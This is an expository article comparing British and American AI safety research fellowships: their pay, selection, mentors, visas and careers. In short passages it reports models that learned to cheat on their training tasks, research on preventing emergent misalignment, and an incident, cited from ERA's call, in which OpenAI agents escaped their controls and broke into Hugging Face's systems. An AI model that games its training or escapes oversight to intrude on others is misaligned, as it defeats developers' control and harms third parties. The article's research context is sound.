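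Another subject is how AI systems might bargain. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change in the way they bargain that reduces the damage from conflict without altering anyone's bargaining position. For example, two AI systems that would sometimes fight over a resource might agree to simulate each fight instead and give the resource to the simulated winner. Each side would get what it would have won anyway, without the destruction. The Center wants fellows to study when AI systems would choose such arrangements on their own, and to test whether current models reason about them correctly.

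Daniel Tan, whom the Center hired from the 2025 round, did the early work on "inoculation prompting" as a fellow. The technique can be used to prevent emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour the examples contain. The model then tends to learn to act this way when asked, and behaves better once the instruction is removed. Anthropic later found that the technique helped with models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Tan's fellowship also led to a long-term collaboration with UK AISI. His case is exceptional, but his project shows that work motivated by s-risks can be useful to people concerned about more ordinary failures.

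The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* began on 29 June and was due to last eight weeks. It offered £4,925 a month, or about £9,000 in all, plus money for travel and visas. The Center preferred fellows to come to London but would consider remote or part-time work. Fellows in the experimental stream could take a suggested question, propose their own or join a project that a staff member had already started.

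Applicants went through four stages:

| Stage | Task | Expected time | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short form | As little as 5 minutes | 22 March |
| 2 | Longer written answers | 1 to 3 hours | 7 April |
| 3 | Research test, for which the Center paid £350 | About 8 hours | 26 April |
| 4 | Video interview | Not given | 15 May |

This selection process is considerate to applicants. Those with little chance can find out after five minutes, and the Center pays about £44 an hour for the longest task. Applicants who wanted to do experiments also presented their test results at the interview, much as researchers do at weekly team meetings.

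The eight weeks are less demanding than they sound. The Center on Long-Term Risk values learning and testing one's fit for research more than finished papers, and some past fellows did not start their main project until more than a month into the programme. Such a late start would be a concern at LASR Labs, which expects a paper by the end of week 13. It matters less at an institute that may want to hire the fellow, because her supervisor can see how she thinks before she has anything to publish.

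### A long trial for a job

The Center openly uses the fellowship to recruit. In 2026 it was looking primarily for people who were seriously considering a move into s-risk research and wanted to test their fit or explore working at the Center. Others could apply but would probably face a higher bar. People could apply for the Center's permanent research jobs through the same link.

Most of the researchers the Center on Long-Term Risk has hired over the last four years are former fellows. Tristan Cook, now the managing director, spent his fellowship modelling how alien civilisations might spread through space, and Niels Warncke, who leads the experimental research, was also a fellow. For 2026 the Center planned to hire two to four researchers, so if that year's group of fellows was about as small as the last one, there may have been nearly as many jobs as fellows.

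The odds of staying on at GovAI are quite different. Fellows who want to stay would usually apply to become Research Scholars, a one-year post with freedom to choose projects and sometimes a secondment to a government department. They might then become Research Fellows on two-year contracts. GovAI names three people it offered longer-term research posts in 2025, all of them former Research Scholars. It planned to support 18 to 20 scholars in 2026, when it expected to host about 100 seasonal fellows. Even if former fellows took all of those posts, at least four in five would have to go elsewhere. GovAI sees this as part of its purpose, since it wants to supply governments, companies and think tanks with people who understand AI.

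Supervision also differs between the two institutes. The Center's four fellows in 2025 joined a small team and almost certainly talked to its researchers every day. GovAI ended that year with 17 people on its research team, too few to supervise each fellow closely in rounds of 25 or more, and some of its fellows have supervisors from its wider network. For them, GovAI works rather like the governance tracks at ERA and Pivotal, except that they also have a large research staff nearby.

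### Fitting in

Fellows at these institutes have a closer relationship with their host but a narrower choice of subject. In 2026 the Center expected to take at most one fellow to work on broad strategy for reducing s-risks, who would need a strong existing interest in the subject. It asked that all candidates either agree with its mission or have a strong interest in one of its priority areas. GovAI's subjects range from biological threats to the labour market, and it asks for a serious interest in AI governance but does not require a particular view of what governments should do.

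An institute can also influence its fellows without telling them what to think. Suppose a fellow at the Center decides halfway through the summer that s-risks are too speculative to work on. Her supervisor most needs to hear this, but may also be deciding whether to offer her a job, so she could reasonably keep it to herself. An ERA fellow who changes her mind about her mentor's research agenda may lose a good reference, but her mentor is less likely to be her next employer, and ERA has tried to create a culture where fellows openly explore varied ideas about existential risk.

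There is little direct evidence that fellows at either institute feel this pressure. Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student who was a fellow at the Center, praised his freedom to pursue his own interests, though the Center chose which testimonials to publish. The Center accepts experienced researchers who don't consider s-risks a priority, and in 2026 it encouraged people who knew little about its work to apply. Selection may have a larger effect than anything that happens during the summer. If most fellows already agree with the mission, and most new staff are former fellows, the institute will seldom employ anyone who thinks its basic approach is wrong.

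Any pressure on GovAI is more likely to affect the tone of its research than the conclusions. When it left Oxford, it described most of its policy work as conservative with a small "c", and said that it had seldom passed judgement on whether there should be more or less regulation. Its researchers now advise AI companies on their safety policies and inform governments. A fellow who wants to learn careful policy analysis would benefit from this, but one who wants to campaign against those companies might find the Research Track frustrating, even though she could choose her subject.

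The Center also keeps much of its strategic research private, and it asks candidates to be cautious about information that could be dangerous if it spread. This may be wise, but a fellow who spends the summer on strategic research could leave with nothing to send to another employer. A fellow who studies model personas has a better chance of publishing and learns skills that other safety teams want.

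A small institute also depends heavily on a few people. The Center's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and the research director who took over part of his role left in August, around the end of that summer's fellowship. The Center kept the fellowship but cut back much of its other work with the wider s-risk community.

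## How the programmes combine subjects and find mentors

ERA, Pivotal, LASR Labs and GovAI all pay people to do research for a few months, but their terms are quite different. The table gives the January 2027 terms for ERA, LASR Labs and GovAI. Pivotal's terms come from the summer 2026 call by Häberli and colleagues, and its pay may change in the longer round that starts in January.

| | ERA | Pivotal | LASR Labs | GovAI |
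|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Tracks | Technical AI safety; AI governance; technical AI governance | The same three, plus AI and biology | Technical AI safety only | Research and Applied, both in AI governance |
| Individual or team | Individual, with teams on request | Usually individual | Teams of 3 or 4 | Individual |
| Who chooses the question | The fellow, with advice | Usually the mentor | Participants rank projects on offer | The fellow (Research); GovAI or a partner (Applied) |
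| Pay | £10,000 | £6,000, or £8,000 for a Senior Fellow | £15,000 | £12,000 |
| Pay per week | £1,000 | About £670 or £890 | About £1,150 | £1,000 |
| Housing | Included in the pay | £2,000 extra for fellows from outside London | No separate allowance | No separate allowance |
| Extension | Six months or more for top fellows | Up to six months | None advertised | None advertised |

Weekly pay makes it easier to compare rounds of different lengths, but housing complicates this. With the £2,000 allowance, a Pivotal Fellow who moves to London gets about £890 a week and a Senior Fellow about £1,110. That leaves the Senior Fellow slightly better off than fellows at ERA and GovAI, who pay rent out of their £1,000. A Fellow who already lives in London gets £670 a week, without the allowance. The Center on Long-Term Risk pays £4,925 a month, or nearly £1,140 a week, which is close to LASR Labs' rate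 but lasts only eight weeks.

Much of the increase in ERA's pay to £10,000 replaces free accommodation. According to Opportunities for Youth (2026), fellows in the summer 2026 round earned the equivalent of £34,125 a year, or about £6,560 for ten weeks, and ERA covered their housing. Fellows in January will get about £3,440 more but must find their own rooms, though ERA helps them look for places together. They will be better off than the summer's fellows if they find a room for less than £344 a week, which may be difficult for a let of only ten weeks.

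GovAI paid an £11,000 stipend in the previous winter round, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2026*. It now pays £12,000 and calls it a salary. ERA and Pivotal still call their payments stipends, so applicants comparing offers may want to ask each programme about tax.

An extension at ERA is not guaranteed either. In its FAQ, ERA mentions only short extensions in select cases, but elsewhere it offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more.

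### Subjects together and apart

ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in January, with 8 to 12 on each track. In its call for applicants, ERA argues that relatively little effort has gone into training people who can work across technical and policy questions. ERA puts the tracks in one office to help with this.

On the governance track in summer 2026, Bella Willhite, a policy analyst, studied who should know when an AI agent fails, and Anastasia Gnatenko studied how British public services could report AI incidents. On the technical track, Cath Ge-Wang was designing tests based on recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems. The three had good reason to discuss their work, because a reporting rule is only useful if it covers things a developer can observe.

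It is harder to establish whether fellows on different tracks work together. ERA lists 24 fellows for that round, each with a different project title, so any joint work was probably done alongside their individual projects. ERA does not consider joint applications, but it says that several fellows have started group projects after arriving in Cambridge and that it will try to form a team for anyone who wants one.

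Shared events are better documented. In 2025 ERA hosted more than 30 speakers and ran more than 15 workshops in eight weeks. It also held an AI policy event at the House of Lords and a two-day conference on technical AI governance in London. An engineer who attends these events will at least meet some people who might use her results, which is less likely if she spends the summer among other engineers.

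Some fellows have also moved between subjects. Jacob Davies, a former ERA fellow, has studied both how to monitor a model's written reasoning and what developers disclose about their systems. He is now a research manager for technical AI governance at ERA. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira worked on policy proposals during an earlier fellowship elsewhere, then tested how well models keep secrets while at ERA. Jazon Szabo came to ERA after two technical programmes, LASR Labs and MATS, and worked on legitimacy and the threat of authoritarianism, which are as much political questions as technical ones.

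These cases don't establish that mixing subjects led to these outcomes. Tzifa-Kratira already had a master's degree in AI, and people who want to cross between subjects will naturally apply to a programme that lets them. The 2022 fellows who moved into AI from other streams might have done so anyway because of the jobs available.

Specialising has practical advantages. LASR Labs can give everyone the same skills assessment and run engineering workshops useful to the whole cohort. Its participants can also divide up an experiment or check one another's code because they use similar methods. GovAI's weekly seminars can go further into policy than a talk that also has to make sense to people who train models. ERA's workshops struggled to suit a mixed audience in 2023, when the programme covered subjects as different as AI, climate change and nuclear war, though its three AI tracks now have much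 more in common.

Specialised training doesn't seem to restrict people's careers much. LASR Labs says its alumni have gone to the EU's AI Office and Coefficient Giving, as well as to technical teams. Its participants can also meet policy researchers over lunch at LISA, while their workshops stay technical. This arrangement is probably better for someone who already knows she wants to do technical research. Someone who is still deciding would learn more from ERA or Pivotal, where she could see both technical and policy work before committing.

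### Why technical AI governance has its own track

ERA's *Our Fellows* gives "Technical Governance" a separate heading in its 2024 list, and Pivotal had added the subject by summer 2025. A project from ERA's summer 2026 round helps explain why. Joshua Obayomi, an undergraduate in computer science and mathematics at Warwick, asked whether reinforcement learning lowers the costs of distributed training (training spread over several sites). The answer to this engineering question affects whether an international agreement on AI could work.

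Many proposals for limiting AI rely on inspectors being able to find the sites where companies train large models. That is feasible if training needs a huge number of chips in one building, because such a building uses too much electricity to hide easily. Developers keep the chips close together because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters and store each parameter's update in two bytes. In the simplest method, each site sends the other 140 gigabytes after every step. This takes nearly 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a training run can have many thousands of steps. Engineers have ways to send less, but distance is still a serious obstacle.

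Reinforcement learning could make it less of one. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the better attempts. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which separate sites can do independently. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text, which the same connection can carry in less than a thousandth of a second. Each site occasionally needs a fresh copy of the model, which is as large as before, but the site can keep working with a slightly old copy while the new one arrives.

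If developers can do much of their training like this, they can spread it over many small sites, and an agreement that covered only the largest data centres would miss some of it. How much it would miss depends on how stale a copy can get before training suffers, and on how much of the work the sites can do between updates. Negotiators need measurements of both before they can decide whether to count buildings, chips or something else.

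Such a project does not fit easily on either of the older tracks. A mentor in technical safety could check the measurements but might not know which rules depend on them, while a treaty expert might know the rules but be unable to check the measurements. The result would not by itself make any model safer, so a technical safety programme might reasonably prefer other projects. ERA says it runs the track because governments cannot enforce rules without independent ways to measure what developers are doing, and it does not want governance to "rely solely on trust or self-reporting".

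The boundaries of the technical AI governance track are still vague. In September 2025, ERA's jobs page, *Join the Team*, put the science of evaluations (how to test AI models reliably) under technical AI governance. For January 2027, ERA lists evaluations under technical AI safety. Of the eight fellows on the track in summer 2026, three worked on monitoring or verifying how people train and run models, three tested how models behave, and two wrote about policy. One of the last two, Mia Baker, wrote about labour policy in Britain, and it is not obvious from her project's title why it was not on the governance track.

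Some of the hardware work now has its own programme, a residency called FASR, for which ERA has six research managers. FASR's projects cover AI security and ways to verify how data centres use their chips. ERA seems to be repeating what it did with AI and biosecurity.

### Where the mentors work

A few employers supply mentors to several of the programmes. The table below lists those that ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs have recently named as examples. The Pivotal entries combine its summer 2026 call with two notices for the previous round: *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) and one in which Pivotal also mentions MIT. A dash means only that the programme did not name that employer as an example.

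| Employer | ERA | Pivotal | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GovAI | Yes | Yes | – |
| Apollo Research | – | Yes | Yes |
| FAR.AI | – | Yes | Yes |
| Redwood Research | – | Yes | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | – | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | – | – |
| RAND, an American policy research institute | Yes | – | – |
| Universities | Cambridge | MIT | Cambridge |

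LASR Labs names nine supervisors from its current and previous rounds. Three are at UK AISI, and three are at Google DeepMind, one of whom is also at FAR.AI. Another has ties to both Cambridge and Anthropic. Of the other two, one is at Apollo Research and one is at LASR Labs' parent, Arcadia Impact. So seven of the nine work for the government's testing institute or have ties to a leading AI company.

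ERA's mentors used to come from a wider range of places. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists 16 people. Ten were at universities, including five doctoral students, and none worked for an AI company. The 16 mentors included two American law professors and a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Seventh Fleet. ERA now mentions Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic when it describes its mentors. The change may be smaller than this suggests, because an organisation trying to attract applicants will mention its best-known mentors first.

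In 2023, three of the 12 mentors on ERA's list worked for Rethink Priorities, which was ERA's legal home at the time.

The programmes share employers more clearly than they share individual mentors. None of LASR Labs' nine supervisors is among the 27 people on ERA's lists for 2023 and 2024, but the lists come from different years, so they can't rule out overlap now. One of the nine, David Africa of UK AISI, also offered a project in spring 2026 through SPAR, which matches beginners with mentors for part-time remote research. He is the only LASR Labs supervisor confirmed to have mentored for another programme, but there are probably others.

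Some mentors have also held other roles in fellowship programmes. Usman Anwar, Fazl Barez and Herbie Bradley have been both mentors and research managers at ERA. Oscar Delaney, a former ERA research manager, has mentored for Pivotal. Jamie Bernardi finished a GovAI fellowship in early 2024 and appears on ERA's list of mentors for the same year.

Using former fellows as mentors helps with the shortage, since each cohort can supply some of the mentors for the next. Recent fellows also remember which parts were confusing. But a programme that relied mostly on its own alumni would risk passing the same assumptions from one cohort to the next, and would have fewer people who had seen the field from outside. Bernardi, at least, was experienced, having co-founded BlueDot Impact and run its AI safety course.

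GovAI also needs outside supervisors. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, each of its London rounds has about 40 to 50 fellows, or two or three fellows for every member of its research team at the end of 2025.

### Why people mentor

In 2022 CERI offered mentors £40 an hour, according to its *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. A mentor who worked an hour a week for ten weeks would have earned £400. That would be useful to a doctoral student, but it probably would not persuade a senior researcher at an AI company to give up ten evenings. It is unclear what the programmes pay their mentors now.

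In the same form, CERI asked people if they had projects they would be excited to support, such as ones they had no time for or ones that needed a research assistant. This suggests a better reason to mentor, which is that a researcher with more ideas than time can get two or three months of full-time work on one of them in exchange for a weekly conversation. Pivotal later made this exchange more direct by having applicants apply to a mentor with a question. According to *Applications Open*, Pivotal looks for researchers who are already working on important open questions and have a research direction a fellow could contribute to.

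Mentors may also be looking for colleagues, and LASR Labs says many of its alumni have kept working with their supervisors. Some presumably mentor because they think the risks are serious and want more people to work on them. A government researcher who can't hire this year can still help train someone another team might hire.

These motives mostly benefit the fellow too, because a mentor who needs the result will pay attention to the project. But the mentor's most urgent task may be a dull one, such as cleaning a dataset for somebody else's paper, which is useful but teaches little about designing an experiment. So applicants to a programme where the mentor defines the project should ask which decisions they would make themselves.

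### What research managers do

Mentors with full-time jobs elsewhere have little time to find out why a fellow is stuck, so research managers do much of this work. At GovAI, each manager coaches 10 to 15 fellows and meets each of them weekly. Managers make sure that fellows set goals and deadlines, and help them look for jobs. They also recruit supervisors, pair them with incoming fellows, and organise speakers and workshops. Supervisors remain mainly responsible for feedback on the research.

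ERA's research managers are more involved in the research itself. They assign each fellow a mentor, help her find and plan a project, and may advise on methods and publication. ERA expects them to know AI safety well, while GovAI prefers research experience but doesn't require it. Many of ERA's managers are also past or prospective ERA mentors. Christina Krawec, who manages governance fellows, previously worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency. A fellow comparing inspections of data centres and nuclear sites could learn a lot from her before speaking to a mentor.

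Research management costs more per fellow than a mentor's weekly hour. In 2025 ERA advertised full-time research manager posts at £62,000 to £75,000 a year, with each manager supporting up to 15 fellows. With 15 fellows, ten weeks of that salary comes to about £800 to £960 per fellow, at least twice the £400 that CERI would have paid a mentor for an hour a week. GovAI currently offers £83,000 to £105,000. These salaries make sense if mentors are scarce, because a manager who handles the schedule, workshops and career advice lets the mentor spend the whole hour on the research.

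A manager with 15 fellows and a 40-hour week has at most two hours and 40 minutes a week for each, and she also has to run events and read applications. She is also unlikely to know all 15 subjects well. ERA's managers give feedback on the research only where their expertise overlaps with the project.

### When the mentor is remote or busy

ERA's mentors normally have an hour-long call with each fellow every week, or about ten hours in all. If a mentor misses three calls because of a conference deadline, the fellow loses nearly a third of that time. Distance matters less because a call can be enough to discuss a draft or a graph, although a fellow can't walk over to her mentor's desk when her code breaks.

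ERA can sometimes arrange extra advisers for projects that cover several fields, and a manager who knows the subject can fill in for a while. But ERA advertised its research manager posts as either remote or in Cambridge, and some as part-time, so a fellow might meet both her mentor and her manager mainly by video call. The other fellows in the office then become more important, especially those who have run into the same bug or read the same papers.

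LASR Labs recommends its programme to people who like working in a team and being accountable to a group. Team members can criticise one another's results, so their work can continue for a week without the supervisor. Teamwork protects against delay better than against a bad idea, since four beginners may all miss a flaw that the supervisor would have spotted at once. At GovAI, a fellow whose outside supervisor is busy can ask researchers in the same office, though they have other fellows to look after.

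### Depending on a few employers

UK AISI supplies mentors to ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs, proposes projects for GovAI's Applied Track and hires former fellows. If it told its staff to stop supervising outsiders, or lost much of its budget, all four programmes would need replacements at the same time and would probably approach the same few organisations.

ERA says it relies on so few because there are "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working on these risks. For some technical subjects, the people who know most about how large models behave work at the companies that build them, and academics may never have trained a model of that size. ERA also says it works with AI companies because it wants research to have practical effects. For example, O'Brien's project on filtering training data can't protect anyone until a developer adopts the method.

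These are good reasons to use company researchers as mentors, but a mentor may unintentionally steer a fellow towards questions that the mentor's employer finds useful and away from ones that could embarrass it. As at the research institutes, a fellow who hopes for a job at the company may go along with this.

There is some evidence that ERA has not become timid. In its call for January 2027, ERA describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their controls in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues from this that the next few years are critical. It published this even though some of its mentors are OpenAI researchers. Ge-Wang's project on loss of control had mentors from UK AISI, who have less reason than a developer's staff to play down such incidents.

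The conflict also varies with the subject. If a fellow is studying what a model's internal activity represents, her mentor's employer probably wants the right answer as much as she does. But Darryl Slabe used his ERA fellowship to study when companies should be criminally liable for dangerous AI development, and a mentor from one of those companies would have been a poor choice. ERA can avoid such pairings because it makes the final match. Pivotal's applicants usually choose a mentor themselves, and a newcomer may not think to ask which findings the mentor's employer would prefer.

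## How the European programmes fit with those in the United States

Many of the employers whose researchers mentor for ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs also supply mentors to programmes in Berkeley. The American programmes generally pay more, and some last twice as long. A fellowship in Cambridge or London can still add something if it takes people the American programmes can't, offers something they don't, or prepares people to join them later. Otherwise it mostly gives the same applicants another place to apply.

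### The American programmes in 2026

MATS, the largest programme, says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. In 2026 it added an autumn round, making three a year. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer round, more than twice as many fellows as ERA and Pivotal combined had on their main AI fellowships that summer. MATS offers $19,200 and free housing for the 12-week round starting on 19 January 2027. The summer round was the same length and paid $15,000. Applicants choose broad subjects, then particular mentors. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer.

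Most MATS fellows work in Berkeley, and a smaller group works in London. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, the programme's listing, says that only a few of the mentors were in Britain and describes London as a fallback for people who can't get an American visa. But MATS does not help with British visas, so London is probably only an option for people who can already work in Britain.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, which has one stream for experiments on AI models and another for strategy and governance. The current round pays $8,400 a month from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The fellowship suits people who want to move into a full-time job in AI safety or start an organisation, and Constellation helps founders with hiring and fundraising. Experts make more than 300 visits a week to Constellation's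 building.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on experiments that the company's researchers propose. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, about twice what LASR Labs will pay in January. Applicants must program fluently in Python, but they do not need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. Applications for the January cohort close on 18 October 2026.

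OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in fields ranging from computer science to social science. Fellows can work remotely or from Constellation's building. OpenAI gives them mentors and computing credits, but no access to its internal systems. Constellation also handles applications for Anthropic's programme and runs the programme's Berkeley workspace, so fellows from three programmes may meet one another.

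The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) runs the programme most like the early Cambridge one. It takes students and early-career researchers for ten weeks in the summer to work on AI, nuclear security or both. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* describes it as practice for leading a research programme. Fellows choose their own questions and approach their own mentors, with help from staff. Like the European programmes, XLab has funding from Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants for it totalling $380,800 in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*.

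| Programme | Round | Pay | Fellows | Help with a US visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 19 January to 10 April 2027 | $1,600 a week, plus housing | 120 in summer 2026 | Yes |
| Astra | September 2026 to February 2027 | About $1,940 a week | Not published | Yes |
| Anthropic | Four months from May or July 2026 | $3,850 a week | More than 200 since early 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | A monthly stipend, amount not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
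| Chicago XLab | 15 June to 22 August 2026 | $1,000 a week, plus housing and meals | 15 to 20 | No |

### Getting a visa

LASR Labs uses Britain's Government Authorised Exchange route. The University of Cambridge's *Government Authorised Exchange (Temporary Work) visa* describes it as a temporary visa for people on approved schemes that share knowledge and experience, open to everyone except British and Irish citizens. *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK*, a guide from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, recommends the route for short research visits and fellowships.

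The other European programmes also help with visas, to varying degrees. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects to be able to sponsor a temporary visa in most cases, and GovAI also offers sponsorship. ERA offered sponsorship in its winter 2026 round, according to the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. In 2024, Pivotal offered advice and money but made fellows responsible for getting the visa, according to its *Entry & Visa Information*.

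In the United States, the rules vary much more between programmes. XLab accepts only American citizens, permanent residents and international students already studying in the country. According to Ogar, CBAI, which runs another American summer fellowship in AI safety, can't sponsor visas but also takes international students who already have permission to work. Anthropic requires its fellows to have the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada before they start.

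MATS and Astra are more open to foreign applicants. Both support applications for the J-1, the American visa for exchange visitors, and MATS covers the cost. Astra also takes foreign students at American universities if their university approves.

A software engineer in Brazil with no right to work in the United States or Britain would be turned down by Anthropic and Chicago, but she could apply to MATS and Astra as well as to ERA, LASR Labs and GovAI. Through MATS she could even work with Anthropic's researchers, who supervise a group of fellows there. The British programmes would give her more chances, but they would not be her only options. An engineer in France would be in much the same position, since she too would normally need a visa for a fellowship in London.

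The British programmes add most for someone from abroad who wants to spend a summer on her own research question, since she can apply to ERA but can't attend the Chicago programme.

It is harder to show that visas explain who joins the European programmes. Americans were the largest national group in ERA's 2023 round, and most of them presumably needed no visa to join a programme in the United States. The European programmes do not seem to publish how many of their fellows wanted to go to Berkeley but could not get a visa, so the only evidence on this is anecdotal.

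### Near UK AISI and Google DeepMind

LASR Labs seems to benefit most from being in London, since most of its recent supervisors work at UK AISI or Google DeepMind. The American programmes are a poor substitute for foreigners who want to do research alongside people from UK AISI, because MATS can't help with visas for its London office and Astra reserves its London desks, which are also at LISA, for fellows already living in Britain.

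However, a fellow doesn't have to be in London to get a mentor from these organisations. MATS lists mentors from UK AISI, GovAI, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. Martin Soto, a former Astra fellow, now works at UK AISI. Many ERA and Pivotal fellows also talk to their mentors mainly by video, so being in the same country may make little difference to supervision.

Location probably matters more for finding a job, because a fellow in London can meet several possible employers in a week. The exchange visa is temporary, so a fellow from abroad would need a different one to stay, such as the Global Talent visa if she qualifies.

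There is even less evidence about European policy bodies, apart from ERA's event at the House of Lords and the LASR Labs alumni at the EU's AI Office. A fellow who wants to work on British or EU rules would learn more from the officials who write them than from engineers in California. It is unclear how many fellows have found jobs through such meetings.

### A first step towards Berkeley

The differences in pay and length suggest spending a couple of months in Cambridge or London first, then going to MATS, and then to a company fellowship. Some people have followed part of this sequence. Pivotal says that former fellows have joined MATS, as well as fellowships at GovAI and the policy institute IAPS, but it does not say how many.

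Others have done the programmes in a different order. Jazon Szabo, for example, went to ERA after LASR Labs and MATS. American fellowships also attract established Europeans. IAPS lists Ben Carroll, who works on national security policy at UK AISI, as a senior fellow for 2026. Catherine Brewer, who studied state surveillance as a Cambridge fellow in 2022, is presumably the same Catherine Brewer who works at Coefficient Giving and now mentors for Astra.

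MATS and Astra do not require previous experience in AI safety, so a beginner can apply without first doing a European programme. But both ask for two references, and Constellation encourages applicants to include one from its own network if they can. This could give a former Pivotal fellow a large advantage over an equally able applicant whose referees are economics professors. If the fellow's mentor was at Redwood Research, for example, which supplies five of the 11 mentors listed for Astra's experimental stream, the mentor's colleagues may be reading her application.

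Testing whether doing a European fellowship first helps would mean comparing MATS applicants who had done one with similar applicants who had not. The comparison would have to account for the fellowships' own selection. Pivotal, for example, accepts only about 3% of applicants, and the people it accepts would probably have done well at MATS anyway.

### Governance and biosecurity

Combining technical work with governance no longer seems to be a European speciality. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page lists 34 mentors for strategy and governance, about three times as many as for experiments. Thirteen of the 34 work at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the European programmes. They include Asya Bergal, who recommended the second grant to the Swiss fellowship in 2021.

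MATS covers even more subjects, with seven tracks that include policy and governance, forecasting, and computer security. In autumn 2026, it added a biosecurity track and one for people who want to start organisations. One of the biosecurity groups described in MATS's *Autumn 2026* studies how to stockpile protective equipment and build shelters against engineered pathogens. Another uses mathematical models to compare the cost-effectiveness of measures against pandemics, especially if AI makes biological attacks easier.

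MATS began its round on 28 September and Pivotal's biodefence fellowship ended on 2 October, so anyone going straight from Pivotal to MATS would have missed the first week of MATS.

Unlike MATS, ERA still has a separate track for technical AI governance. But the Longterm Wiki lists technical governance and the governance of computing power among MATS's summer 2026 subjects, so a fellow could do similar work at MATS.

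The American programmes now offer more on nuclear risk. XLab accepts projects on nuclear winter and civil defence, which it considers neglected, and on how AI might affect nuclear security. It is presumably the Chicago fellowship that ERA recommended when it dropped its other subjects. That was good advice for Americans, but Europeans who want to study nuclear winter can't follow it without the right to work in the United States, and neither ERA nor Pivotal has a track for them.

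### One applicant's winter round

A student who applied to seven programmes, mostly for places in early 2026, later published the hours spent on each application and the results. The student had already tested AI systems for weaknesses during an internship and been first author of a conference paper on another subject.

| Programme | Format | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Paid, in person | 22 | Reached a mentor's work test; no offer |
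| Astra | Paid, in person | 15.5, plus a 2-hour coding test shared with MATS | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | Paid, in person | 3.5 | Offer, declined |
| LASR Labs | Paid, in person | 4 | Declined the final interview |
| SPAR (autumn 2025) | Unpaid, online | 9 | Offer |
| MARS | Unpaid, mostly online, with two weeks in Cambridge | About 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| CHAI (summer 2026 internship) | Paid, in person | 3 | Still waiting |

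The student spent about 61 hours in all, 45 of them on the four paid winter programmes. The two in Berkeley took 37.5 of those 45 hours, although LASR Labs would have taken longer if the student had gone to the final interview.

MATS took so long mainly because the questions set by individual mentors needed 13 hours. For Astra, the student spent five hours designing an experiment, running it and preparing a presentation, and another seven on work tests from UK AISI and Redwood Research. The student then had a half-hour interview with Google DeepMind and got a place, despite being convinced that the interview had gone badly. UK AISI and Google DeepMind, which are part of London's appeal, were both assessing the student for a fellowship in California.

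ERA asked for a form, a short recorded interview and an hour-long conversation. The student liked this process best because the questions were abstract and difficult and prompted some hard thinking about AI risk. By the student's estimate, ERA made offers to about 1% of applicants, while MATS was said to accept about 8%. The student spent 3.5 hours applying to ERA and got in, but spent 22 hours applying to MATS and did not. If those figures are roughly right, ERA was the more selective programme, so average acceptance rates are a poor guide to one person's chances.

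The student wanted to work in Berkeley and return to Constellation, and so turned down the Cambridge and London programmes for Astra. ERA presumably gave the place to someone else, so the application may have had little effect on ERA's selection round beyond taking up both sides' time.

This is only one successful case, and people with seven rejections are less likely to publish how many hours they spent applying. But it shows why strong applicants apply on both sides of the Atlantic. Once someone has written the long answers for MATS, they can reuse much of the material in other applications, and adding ERA takes an afternoon.

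### Competing for the same people

LASR Labs, ERA, Pivotal, GovAI and MATS all start between 11 and 19 January 2027, and Anthropic's next cohort begins the same month, so nobody can take more than one full-time place. The deadlines for MATS, ERA and LASR Labs were a week apart in September, which made it easy to apply to all three. GovAI plans to decide in October and MATS in November, so someone who applied to both might have to answer GovAI before knowing whether MATS will offer them a place in Berkeley.

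The programmes share mentors as well as applicants. Dave Banerjee of IAPS, who conducted the student's final interview for ERA, also mentors for Astra. Tyler Tracy of Redwood offered a project through Pivotal, while several of his colleagues offer theirs through Astra. If the field is short of mentors' time, the European and American programmes compete for it, and a new programme creates more places only if it finds new mentors or uses teams and research managers to help existing mentors supervise more fellows.

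In any one season the European fellowships mostly compete with MATS and Astra for the strongest applicants, but someone who does both a European and an American programme over two years may gain something from each. She could finish at ERA in March, spend April and May improving her paper, and start at MATS in June. ERA and Pivotal run two rounds a year and MATS runs three, so people no longer have to wait a whole year between programmes.

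The organisers are fairly willing to recommend other programmes. Pivotal recommends ERA to applicants who want someone to find them a mentor. In its call for summer 2026, LASR Labs described MATS, Pivotal, ERA and PIBBSS (another AI safety research fellowship) as excellent preparation for a technical career. It thought its own programme might be better for people who want to write an academic-style paper in a team, learn in depth about many kinds of project, and practise judging which ones matter.

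The student objected to much the same feature of LASR Labs, which admits people before they know which projects it will offer. This seemed risky to the student, who had a definite research interest.

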